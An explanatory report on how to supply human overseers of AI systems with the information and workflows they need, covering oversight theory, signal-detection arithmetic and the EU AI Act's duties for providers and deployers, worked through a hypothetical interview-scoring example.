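# Information and workflows for human oversight of AI, from regulation to interface

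## What it means to oversee an AI system in use

Human oversight of an AI system means watching the system while people use it and stepping in when it creates a risk. Lawmakers and regulators rely on it where software helps decide who gets a job, a welfare payment or a medical treatment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The paper describes monitoring as continuously observing what the system does against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. An intervention is an action that changes what the system or its users do, from correcting one output to retraining the model. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to assign the task to somebody and prepare that person for it, so a colleague who happens to spot an odd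 result is not an overseer.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists overriding, suspending or disregarding an automated output as typical interventions. The EDPS sees oversight as a way to deal with the errors that remain after sound design and testing. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS regards it as badly designed and wants it kept out of use until someone has dealt with the risk.

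### The parties, and an example from hiring

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes two organisations, the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, as an employer or a hospital does. The overseer is a person assigned to monitor the system in use and to intervene when it creates a risk. The person affected suffers the consequences of a bad output and, as the European Data Protection Supervisor warned in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), may not know that a system is being used to judge them. The Act's main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

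Gaube and colleagues work through a hiring case that shows all four. An employer asks applicants to record video answers to interview questions. One module of the AI system transcribes the answers. Another, trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, turns the transcript into a suitability score from 0 to 100, which a hiring manager uses to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview. The weak point is the transcript, which is less accurate when the audio is poor and even less so when the applicant's first language is not English. Transcription errors can make an applicant's score lower than it should be. Suppose, for illustration, that the employer processes 5,000 interviews a month and that the system seriously mis-scores 250 of them, or one in twenty.

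In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), the speech-recognition researcher Allison Koenecke says that many Fortune 100 companies already use one such tool, HireVue, which transcribes and scores recorded answers. HireVue's chief science officer told Axios that its assessments help ensure that employers evaluate candidates only on job-related skills. Transcription is also less accurate for some speakers than for others. The AI Incident Database reproduces a Guardian report on an Australian study of AI recruitment, in which one vendor put its word error rate (roughly, the share of words the software gets wrong) below 10% on average for English speakers in the United States and at 12 to 22% for non-native speakers with accents from other countries.

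It is much less certain that such errors affect the score. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested this by transcribing two sets of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 participants, using one human method and four automatic ones, and training scoring models on the different transcripts. The commercial speech recognisers were biased in nearly every comparison between groups, but this did not meaningfully bias the interview scores. Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews*, found that problems with recording quality were rare and only modestly related to evaluations. Both results count against assuming that a hiring system of this type will discriminate. They do not rule out bad scores for individuals, because groups can score similarly overall even when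 a few applicants with broken microphones are scored wrongly. The example is hypothetical, and its 5% error rate is not an estimate for any real product. An employer who found one serious error in twenty would have reason to ask whether the system should be in use at all, although the EDPS does not define "frequent" numerically.

### What makes an overseer effective

The employer could assign a hiring manager to look out for those 250 errors and still catch none of them. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out what might be missing. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if that person has sufficient knowledge of the situation ("epistemic access"), causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. They reach this definition by argument and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much knowledge or power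 is enough depends on the system. The definition is useful in practice because it shows how little of this an overseer can supply alone.

Knowledge of the situation covers what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which actions are available and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be perfect, but a hiring manager who sees only a score of 41 cannot tell whether the candidate was weak or the microphone was poor. The provider has to explain where the system fails, and the screen has to show something about the recording as well as the result. Sterz and colleagues note that the AI Act's list of what an overseer should understand includes the system's output but not its input, which is where the fault begins in this example. Overseers also need training. EDPS describes a risk assessment tool for partner violence in the Basque Country whose scores police officers and judges reportedly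 could not interpret with confidence because they had too little training.

Causal power means that the overseer can make a real difference to the risk. For a scoring tool, it may be enough that the manager can disregard the score and report the fault to the provider, but a factory robot needs a stop button. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's corrections. Poland's job centres came close to this between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined their level of support, and advisers had formal authority to change the category. According to EDPS, heavy workloads and unclear rules held advisers back from doing so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In its checklist, EDPS therefore asks organisations to write the power to override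 into the overseer's task description and to let overseers halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

In the definition, self-control means being able to decide on any of the available actions and to follow through, and working conditions can destroy it. If overseeing a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, Sterz and colleagues count the oversight as ineffective, whoever holds the job. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. US investigators faulted both the driver's distraction and Uber's design, which did too little to detect or prevent such distraction. When EDPS restated the four conditions in 2025, it replaced self-control with "agency", meaning the ability to override when appropriate. That wording is close to causal power and leaves out boredom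 and fatigue, which EDPS covers elsewhere in the same document.

An overseer with knowledge, power and a clear head may still not want to intervene. Overseers also need fitting intentions, meaning that they intend to reduce risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices automatically. Staff could in theory review and override the notices, but EDPS reports that management targets rewarded volume over accuracy and many employees let the notices through unread. In hiring, a manager whose job is to find the best candidates may have to invite someone with a lower score to correct an unfair one, and Sterz and colleagues expect these two duties to conflict. Experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending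 support this expectation. According to EDPS's summary, participants were no more inclined to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests, more hopefully, that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely, but acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop an overseer who means harm.

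Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility also requires knowledge, causal power and self-control, so an overseer who lacks any of these is not morally responsible for harm they fail to prevent, whatever their job title. People's own sense of responsibility seems to follow the same pattern. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This is evidence about feelings of responsibility, not about how well either group would perform. EDPS picked the public cases because oversight had failed, so they show how one missing condition can defeat oversight, but not how often it succeeds when all four conditions are met.

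### Layers and tiers

Much of what an overseer needs has to come from elsewhere, so someone has to identify the sources. Researchers in AI, human-computer interaction, psychology, philosophy and law discussed the wider problem of oversight at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, from 29 June to 4 July 2025. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports the outcome. One sentence of its summary states that effective oversight requires identifying "information and workflows across regulatory, technical, and interface layers". The report does not specify which information or workflows, or define the three layers.

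One workable reading of "layer" is the place where an oversight requirement or signal arises. The regulatory layer consists of laws, standards and contracts. The technical layer consists of the running system's models, metrics and logs, which are automatic, time-stamped records of what the system did. The interface layer consists of displays and controls. The seminar's working groups used the word in several ways. One wrote of legal, institutional and design or technical layers, and another wrote of technical, human and organisational layers.

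Gaube and colleagues, who developed the seminar's ideas into a framework, use "layer" in yet another sense, to mean a group of overseers. "Tier" is a better word here because it avoids confusion with the other senses. The real-time tier watches single outputs and can change them before they do harm. In the hiring example, this is the hiring manager, who can ignore a score and assess the applicant independently. A technician in the systemic tier looks for patterns across many outputs, such as a shift in the scores of one group of applicants, and can stop the scoring module. The compliance tier monitors compliance with legal and contractual duties. Its compliance officer judges whether a reported problem is a fairness issue and can also stop the module.

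This idea of oversight is wider than that of Sterz and colleagues (2024), who treated monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions as extra duties an overseer might have. The hiring figures support the wider idea. A manager who handles 100 applicants a month would see about five seriously mis-scored ones on average, and could easily attribute each low score to a poor interview. Only someone who compares thousands of scores can see that the low ones cluster among applicants with poor transcripts. That person usually discovers the pattern too late to help applicants the manager has already rejected.

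Layers sort information by where it arises, and tiers sort people by what they watch. Every tier draws on every layer, as the hiring example shows:

| | Regulatory layer | Technical layer | Interface layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time tier (hiring manager) | The provider's warning that scores are unreliable when audio is poor | Audio quality and estimated transcription errors for this interview | An alert beside the score and a control for setting it aside |
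| Systemic tier (technician) | Accuracy and fairness limits in the contract | Scores and error rates by applicant group over time | A dashboard that marks measures out of bounds |
| Compliance tier (compliance officer) | Non-discrimination law | Logs of scores and of managers' overrides | A case file that gathers reports from the other tiers |

Merging the two divisions would leave the law to compliance staff, the data to engineers and the screen to the hiring manager. The provider's warning about poor audio would then stay in a contract folder, and the hiring manager, the one person who could act on it that afternoon, would never read it.

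### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI often use "in the loop" and "on the loop" interchangeably to describe a person's role. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates the two by a causal test. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce its decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process reaches a decision by default but the person can prevent, change or override it. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. For example, a person who must approve an action before the system takes it is in the loop, while a person who has thirty seconds to veto the action before the system takes it anyway is on the loop.

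Whether the hiring manager is in the loop or on the loop depends on the process. The manager is in the loop for invitations, because nobody is invited until the manager decides. For the scores, the manager is on the loop, because the system produces them unaided and the manager can only disregard them afterwards. If the employer later set the system to reject everyone scoring below 40 automatically, the manager would no longer be in the loop for those rejections, and would be on the loop only if they could find and reverse them.

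Baum and Laux hold that oversight always belongs to the on-the-loop role. A manager who must approve every invitation, but clicks "approve" without looking, is a necessary part of the decision but does not oversee it. Similarly, EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it. The tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output is called automation bias. Police in Durham, England, had the final say on whether to charge suspects or send them to a rehabilitation programme, but they often followed the risk category that an algorithm assigned.

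Baum and Laux distinguish kinds of on-the-loop work by whether the overseer can act before an output takes effect, however long that takes. If the employer holds all scores until a weekly review, the reviewer can still correct them before they affect this week's applicants, whereas a technician who studies last month's logs can only improve future scores. People can also act in advance, for example by setting a minimum audio quality for the recordings the system may score and revising it as results come in.

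One person often holds both roles. The legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, whose seminar talk Langer and colleagues summarise, notes that overseers under the AI Act can be employees who use the system for their own work, as the hiring manager does. Baum and Laux accept that this is sometimes unavoidable, but say that using the scores every day makes the manager more familiar with the system and reduces the distance needed to doubt it. They propose displaying independent benchmarks that can contradict the manager's judgement, and placing a separate overseer with no vacancy to fill in the systemic or compliance tier. They expect these measures to reduce the conflict between the roles but not remove it.

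## Working out what an overseer needs to know

An employer that has appointed overseers still has to decide what to show them. It works better to start with the actions an overseer could take than with the available data, because an AI system produces far more data than anyone can read. The employer can then identify the decision behind each action and list what the overseer must know to decide well. In the hiring example, the manager can set aside an applicant's score. To decide whether to do so, the manager needs to know whether that particular score is reliable, and the system's average accuracy across all applicants is of little help.

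### From monitoring to intervening

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of four steps. An overseer monitors the system, assesses any risk against the goals of oversight, decides what to do, and intervenes or deliberately does not. The overseer then monitors the effects of any intervention. The model comes from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does.

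One person can complete the loop in a minute. In the paper's radiology example, a radiologist sees that an AI tool has misread a scan, judges that the mistake endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and corrects the report. The slower loop, over many scans, involves several people. A clinical safety officer reviews the trends, a committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the fault to the vendor. Each of them relies on what someone else has found or decided, so a list of information needs has to cover what people pass on to each other as well as what they see on screen.

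Gaube and colleagues name three preconditions for monitoring, all of which concern cues. A cue is information that helps an overseer tell a faulty output from a sound one, such as a low confidence estimate, a result that breaks a professional rule, or a month of scores that looks different from the month before.

The cue has to be available while the overseer can still act on it. A warning about poor audio doesn't help an applicant if the manager sees it after rejecting them. Cues are also harder to find when an organisation spreads them across systems, for instance by keeping recordings in one program and scores in another. Some cues arise far from the failure they explain, as when a crackling recording leads to a low score.

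The overseer also has to notice the cue, which is harder with a cluttered screen, too little time or too little training, and then interpret it correctly. An estimated word error rate of 18%, for example, does not help a manager who does not know at what error rate the scores become unreliable. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear standards for what counts as a problem, and feedback on past outcomes. Feedback is hard to get in hiring, because an employer never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. The manager would have to learn from second assessments of the same interviews instead.

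An overseer can intervene only if they are able to act and the action is feasible at that moment. Being able to act takes authority, skill, willingness and an accurate view of the situation, as well as coordination where several people share the work. A hiring manager can easily rewatch one interview but cannot watch all 5,000. A technician may have permission to stop the scoring module, yet hesitate to do so if the employer has no other way of assessing that month's applicants. These preconditions break down the knowledge and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require into points an employer can check one at a time.

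To help with that check, Gaube and colleagues provide a documentation template. The first part covers the task's goals and risks, the AI system and its known failure modes, the people who use it, and the organisation around them. The second part describes, for each tier, the purpose of oversight, the supporting technology, the overseers and their authority, and the reporting arrangements. It also records how the oversight tools themselves can fail, for example through late data. The third part applies the loop to each tier, recording which signals an overseer receives, how to interpret them, how often to look, how to assess risk, what rules govern the decision, and which interventions are possible.

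The researchers filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring version showed a risk that responsibility would be unclear between two designated overseers. This is some evidence that the exercise is worth doing, but the researchers had designed the template themselves and did not test whether oversight improved. The hiring version also leaves the hardest entry, the decision rule, almost blank. The rule is only that all overseers rely on their training, duties and discretion, and it includes no word error rate at which a manager should distrust a score. Two older methods, one from aviation and one from industrial safety, help fill such gaps.

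### Task analysis

Goal-directed task analysis, which the engineer Mica Endsley developed, starts with the goals of a job and breaks them into subgoals. The analyst identifies the decisions each subgoal requires and the information needed for each decision. Endsley and Rodgers (1994), in *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for En Route Air Traffic Control*, applied the method to the controllers who direct aircraft between airports. They interviewed eight experienced controllers who were teaching at the US Federal Aviation Administration's academy, and replayed real incidents to help them remember. They also studied videotapes of simulated traffic, because experts tend to overgeneralise when they describe their own work.

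The resulting list has three levels. At the first, a controller perceives the basic facts, such as an aircraft's altitude. At the second, the controller comprehends what they mean, such as how far the aircraft has strayed from its assigned altitude. This level also includes how much to trust the displayed position and altitude. At the third, the controller projects what will happen next, such as how close the aircraft will come to another.

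For the hiring manager, the facts might be a score of 41 and a crackling recording. Comprehension means realising that the transcript has probably lost enough words to lower the score. Projection means seeing that a rejection today would end the application before anyone had listened to the answers. If the screen displays only the facts, the manager has to work out the rest. Endsley and Rodgers cite a study of controllers' errors that suggests how often people fail at this. In that study, 14% of the errors involved misidentifying information on the radar display, while 47% involved inappropriate use of data that was already displayed, and some errors involved both.

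The method has limits that matter for AI. It lists what people would ideally like to know, whether or not any instrument can supply it, and it does not rank the items. It also leaves out static knowledge, such as rules and procedures, because it covers only changing facts about the situation. An overseer of an AI system needs both. For example, an alert about poor audio is useful only to a manager who knows that poor audio lowers scores. The method also relies on experienced people. The eight controllers had an average of six years' experience at full performance level, but nobody has that much experience with a newly released scoring tool, so the provider's test results have to take its place.

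### Control structures

Task analysis examines one job at a time, but large accidents often involve many. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, illustrated this with the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping company had each tried to save money on things like schedules and crew working patterns, and none could easily see how their decisions combined. He therefore described safety as a control problem that runs from government through regulators and managers to the staff who do the work. Laws, policies and plans pass down the levels, while logs, incident reports and reviews pass up.

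Rasmussen also distrusted task analysis that prescribes a sequence of acts. He argued that people depart from instructions for good reasons, and that civil servants can strike by following their rules exactly. This objection applies less to Endsley's method, because it records goals and decisions without fixing the order of work.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) also treats safety as a control problem. Its procedure, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then maps who controls what. A controller is any person or device that issues commands to a process. Every controller has a process model, which is a picture of the state of that process, and needs feedback to keep the picture accurate. A person's process model is usually called a mental model.

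The analyst starts with a responsibility, works out what must be known to carry it out, and then identifies the feedback that would provide that knowledge. In the handbook's aircraft example, an automatic brake controller must pulse the brakes in a skid, so it has to detect skidding, which requires the wheel speeds. The flight crew must disable this controller if it malfunctions, so they need reports of its faults. The same steps apply to the technician in the hiring case, who must stop the scoring module when transcription fails for a group of applicants. The technician has to know about the failure, and so needs transcription errors broken down by group. A dashboard of average scores could lead the technician to believe that transcription was working for everyone.

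Drawing the map can expose faults before any detailed analysis. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers who lack the feedback they need, feedback that goes to people who cannot act on it, and several controllers who can issue conflicting commands. The hiring case of Gaube and colleagues has a mild form of the first fault. Its compliance officer can stop the module but monitors only the problems that other people report. If the manager and the technician both miss a problem, the officer may never hear of it. Direct access to the logs would make that less likely.

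An arrow on the map shows only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that people and machines might not carry out a command, so overseers also need feedback on their own interventions. A manager who sets a score aside should be able to confirm that it no longer affects the shortlist.

### Monitoring as signal detection

Even a well-chosen cue rarely shows for certain whether an output is faulty. Some applicants with crackling recordings get accurate scores, and some with clear recordings get inaccurate ones. Signal detection theory describes how people and machines make decisions on such uncertain evidence. Flagging a faulty output is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a sound output is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty outputs that the observer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound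 outputs that the observer flags.

Both rates depend on how well the observer can tell faulty from sound and on how readily the observer raises a flag. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures the ability to tell them apart. In the simplest version of the theory, the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for sound outputs and another, equally wide, for faulty ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is

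d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The criterion is the strength of evidence at which the observer raises a flag. Its usual measure is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

which is zero for an observer with no leaning either way, positive for one who tends to stay silent, and negative for one who flags readily.

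Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why sensitivity and criterion need to be measured separately. In a memory test, one person has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and another has 98% and 50%. If half the items are old and half new, the first person gets 84% of them right and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of 2.0. The second simply says "old" more often. An employer that compared two reviewers by percentage correct might send one for training when that reviewer only needed a different instruction about when to flag a problem. The right criterion depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In pill dispensing, as *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* explains, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption while a miss can lead to a dispensing error, so it is better to flag more often.

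*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to oversight and counts both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Inaccuracy is simpler to judge, because anyone can compare a transcript with what the applicant said. Unfairness requires a chosen standard. One employer might compare the average scores of different groups, and another might check whether equally qualified applicants get equal scores. Until the employer picks a standard, nobody can count hits or false alarms for unfairness. *Safety management*, a paper on safety as a multi-level control problem, similarly states that successful control requires a "preference function", a way of ranking outcomes, as well as a model of the system and the means to observe and control it. Psychologists have often described judgements about discrimination in terms of signal detection, but *Detecting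 Gender Discrimination* (2026) describes researchers' views on the roles of sensitivity and bias as speculation.

### How errors slip through the chain

Suppose the employer adds a warning tool that flags interviews with doubtful transcripts, and that it flags 80% of the seriously mis-scored interviews and 10% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. Of the 5,000 interviews in a month, 250 have serious scoring errors. The tool flags 200 of these, along with 475 of the other 4,750. Managers therefore receive 675 alerts, of which only about 30% are real. Most alerts are false, even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, because interviews without serious scoring errors outnumber those with them by nineteen to one.

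If the managers recognise 70% of the real problems among their alerts, they catch 140:

250 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 140

The tool misses 50 errors and the managers dismiss 60, so 110 applicants keep a seriously wrong score. The tool catches 80% of the errors and the managers correct 70% of those, so only 56% are corrected overall. The two rates multiply because each stage can work only on what the previous stage passed on. If each of the five preconditions held 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones held, overseers would correct only 59% of errors.

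The same arithmetic helps an employer decide what to improve. Raising the managers' recognition rate to 85% would halve their losses and bring the total caught to 170. Raising the tool's hit rate to 90% would also halve its losses, but the total would reach only about 158 and, at the same d′, the false-alarm rate would double to 20%. Training managers cannot raise the total above 200 while they examine only the interviews that the original tool flags.

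Managers also raise false alarms. Suppose they wrongly accept 20% of the 475 false alerts, setting aside 95 sound scores. The tool and the managers together then have a hit rate of 56% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, which gives a d′ of about 2.2, hardly better than the tool alone. In this example, the human check mainly raises the threshold for intervening. It avoids 380 needless reassessments but lets through 60 more real errors.

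The calculation is valid only if the employer measures the 70% on interviews the tool flagged. Those interviews may have bad sound, which would make their errors easier to recognise than errors in general.

### What each overseer in the hiring case needs

Working backwards from the interventions gives the list below. Much of its content comes from Gaube and colleagues, but they give no schedule, so the frequencies are illustrative.

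| Tier | Decision | Cue | Source of the cue | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time (hiring manager) | Set this score aside and assess the applicant independently? | Poor audio or a high estimated word error rate | Warning tool, read alongside the provider's account of when scores become unreliable | Every interview, before the decision on an invitation |
| Real-time (hiring manager) | Report a fault to the technician? | Several scores set aside for the same reason | The manager's record of overrides | Weekly |
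| Systemic (technician) | Stop the scoring module? | Scores or transcription errors for one group of applicants outside the agreed limits | Dashboard that draws on the logs | Daily |
| Systemic (technician) | Ask the provider to repair or retrain the system? | Machine transcripts that differ from human transcripts of the same recordings | Random sample of interviews | Monthly |
| Compliance (compliance officer) | Treat a problem as a fairness issue and stop the module? | A pattern that breaches the chosen fairness standard | Reports from the other overseers, and the logs behind them | On every report, and quarterly |

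Two of these cues may be hard to supply. Calculating the true word error rate requires a correct transcript, so a live tool can only estimate it. The technician can compare groups only if somebody records each applicant's group. An employer that draws up the table before buying the system can ask the provider about both.

### Limits of working backwards

An overseer has a predefined cue only for failures that somebody foresaw. Suppose an update attached a few applicants' answers to other applicants' names. The audio would be clear, the transcripts accurate and the group averages normal, so every cue in the table could look fine. STPA covers more than a list of broken parts because it starts from unwanted states of the whole system. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a crew flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, which an analysis of technical failures may omit. But STPA still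 depends on what the analysts can imagine.

A cue that doesn't presuppose a particular failure offers some protection against failures nobody anticipated. For example, a person could assess a random sample of interviews from scratch and compare the results with the scores. Any large discrepancy would be worth investigating, whatever its cause. But a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one applicant in a hundred, a sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including an affected applicant.

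But adding a cue for every possibility makes the relevant one harder to find. Endsley and Rodgers's list for air traffic controllers has dozens of items, whose importance changes from moment to moment. They describe a near-collision between two airliners. The controller knew of the potential conflict but became preoccupied with secondary tasks, and neither followed it up nor told the relief controller. One pilot avoided the collision with an evasive manoeuvre that injured 24 people.

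Rasmussen concluded from field studies that people doing familiar work seldom analyse the whole situation. They use only the information that distinguishes between the actions they are considering. This suggests testing each proposed cue by asking whether the overseer would act differently if it changed. For the hiring manager, audio quality passes this test but the scoring module's version number does not, although the technician may need it.

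Working backwards from the existing controls can also entrench weak ones. If a manager can only use or ignore an interview score, a list of what the manager needs to know for that choice will leave out transcription errors, because the manager has no way to correct them. Yet correcting the transcript and rescoring the interview might help the applicant more than ignoring the score. Leveson and Thomas reduce this risk by starting with the hazards, then deriving responsibilities, control actions and feedback, in that order. An employer can do the same by asking what would have prevented an unfair rejection before asking what the current software allows.

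## What the law requires providers and deployers to pass on

An employer may know what information its overseers need but be unable to supply it. Only the provider has tested how scores change when the audio is poor, and usually only the provider can build a warning into the software. For high-risk AI systems, the EU AI Act requires providers to hand over some of this information and deployers to prepare people to use it. These systems face the Act's strictest requirements for permitted uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes recruitment software among them.

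Some of the information goes to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. In the hiring example, the flows look like this:

| Article | From | To | When | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider's risk assessors | Provider's designers | Before sale and throughout the system's life | The risk that poor audio lowers an applicant's score |
| 11 | Provider | Authorities and assessors who check compliance | Before sale, with later updates | Test results, choice of metrics, how the system computes a score |
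| 13 | Provider | Employer | With the system | Instructions for use, including accuracy and known causes of error |
| 14(3) | Provider | Employer | Before sale | A built-in warning, or a review step for the employer to carry out |
| 14(4) | Provider, by way of the employer | Overseers | During use | The means to monitor, interpret, override and stop the scoring |
| 26(1)–(2) | Employer | Overseers | Before and during use | Training, authority and support |
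| 26(5) | Employer | Provider and authorities | When monitoring reveals a risk | A report that some scores are unreliable |
| 26(11) | Employer | Applicants | When it uses the system on them | Notice that an AI system helps to assess them |
| 27 | Public employer, but not most private ones | Market surveillance authority | Before first use | An assessment of the effects on fundamental rights |
| 86 | Employer | An applicant who asks | After the decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

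### From the provider's files to the employer

Articles 9 and 11 require the provider to produce information that the employer mostly doesn't see. The provider must run a risk management system under Article 9 and keep technical documentation under Article 11, with contents prescribed by an annex to the Act. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turned Articles 9 to 15 and that annex into a checklist of 94 items and 488 questions for developers of recruitment software. They wrote it with a bank's compliance and software teams for CV-screening tools built on another company's language model, but most of the questions apply equally well to interview scoring.

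The provider answers one question by listing the known risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that may arise when people use the system as intended, and another, under Article 14, by matching each risk to an oversight measure. If the provider has listed "poor audio lowers scores" but has no measure to match it, it discovers the gap before any employer buys the product.

The technical documentation explains in more detail how a system fails. Punzi and colleagues ask about the limits of each performance metric, the threshold for an acceptable result, and how the provider detects inputs unlike those in its tests. An employer could learn a lot from the answers, but this documentation is for the people who check compliance, and the employer gets the instructions for use instead.

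According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the Act requires the instructions to state the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy. They must also cover foreseeable risks, oversight measures and maintenance. The provider has to include input data specifications and performance for specific groups of people only "when appropriate".

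A provider that knows poor audio makes the interview scores less accurate has to say so. It might argue that separate figures for non-native speakers are not appropriate, but its own advertising could count against it. The Act's definition of intended purpose covers promotional and sales materials as well as the instructions (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). A brochure that offers the tool for applicants worldwide would make it hard to justify leaving out figures for non-native speakers. Punzi and colleagues also ask whether a provider that leaves out group figures has said so in the instructions. If it has not, an employer could assume that the system works equally well for everyone.

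A provider can pass on only what it knows. If it builds its system on another company's general-purpose model, the Act entitles it to less documentation about that model than the authorities can obtain. Punzi and colleagues expect this limited access to weaken the deployer's oversight.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure. The provider can build a measure into the system where this is technically feasible, such as a warning beside the score. It can also specify a measure that is appropriate for the deployer to carry out, such as having a person listen to every interview with a doubtful transcript. The provider has to identify the measure in both cases, so an employer that receives a scoring tool without any suggested oversight measures should ask the provider why they are missing.

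The European Commission's *Article 14* page then lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect and address anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
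- intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight, which concern the overseer's knowledge, causal power, self-control and intentions. The list covers the first two well. It touches on self-control by including awareness of automation bias, but an overseer can know about the bias and still be too tired to resist it. The list doesn't address intentions, so a manager could have all five abilities and still not want to correct an unfair score.

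The duty is also indirect. The provider must supply the system to the deployer in such a way that overseers have these abilities, but it owes the overseers nothing directly and in most cases will never meet them.

*Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2021, is an early attempt to turn the list into design decisions. It applies the draft version of Article 14 to an AI system for the City of Helsinki's education division, meant to identify students who may need extra support. For each ability, it proposes measures at the technical, socio-technical and governance layers.

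Under the proposals for stopping the system, engineers should make the AI a separate module, so that students and teachers can still see grades and courses while it is off. Teachers should learn where else to find the data, and have a way to alert engineers and governance staff if they believe the system is causing widespread harm. The people with the power to stop the system need enough autonomy to use that power. The hiring equivalent is a scoring module that the technician can switch off without locking managers out of the recordings.

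The proposals for detecting anomalies fit together less well. In the technical layer, engineers write code that catches unexpected outputs and sends them to a colleague as repair tickets. In the socio-technical layer, staff learn what normal output looks like and whom to tell when they see something else. But the governance layer offers counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a person to get a better result. An applicant might learn from one that a longer answer would have raised the score, but would not learn that the transcript had lost half of their answer.

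Lawmakers also changed two requirements between the draft and the final article. Under the draft, overseers had to "fully understand" the system and be able to deal with signs of anomalies "as soon as possible". Under the final article, they must "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations, and the phrase "as soon as possible" is gone. The first change is realistic, because few people could fully understand a machine-learning model. The second leaves applicants worse off, because a manager who learns of a transcription fault after sending the rejections has complied with the wording but can no longer prevent the harm.

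### What the deployer owes its overseers

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must take measures to ensure that it follows the system's instructions. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The article doesn't define any of these terms, and the deployer is free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out the provider's oversight measures.

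It also contains no express duty to give overseers the instructions for use. A regulator could well treat this as part of training or support, but an employer could comply with the letter of Article 13's chain even if the instructions never left its purchasing department. The easy remedy is to divide the instructions by role. The hiring manager needs a page on when scores become unreliable, the technician needs the accuracy figures and the description of the logs, and the compliance officer needs the intended purpose and the known risks.

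The competence requirement in Article 26(2) has become more important since the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Article 4 originally required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to Recital 8 of the Omnibus, they now only have to take measures to support its development. That general duty would do little for a hiring manager who had watched an introductory video and still could not interpret a score, whereas Article 26(2) would help because it requires the competence that this particular job demands.

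The same regulation may make it easier to collect the group data the technician needs. The law already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. According to recital 9, the regulation extends this permission to deployers in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. An employer still has to justify collecting the data, but can no longer assume that the law forbids it.

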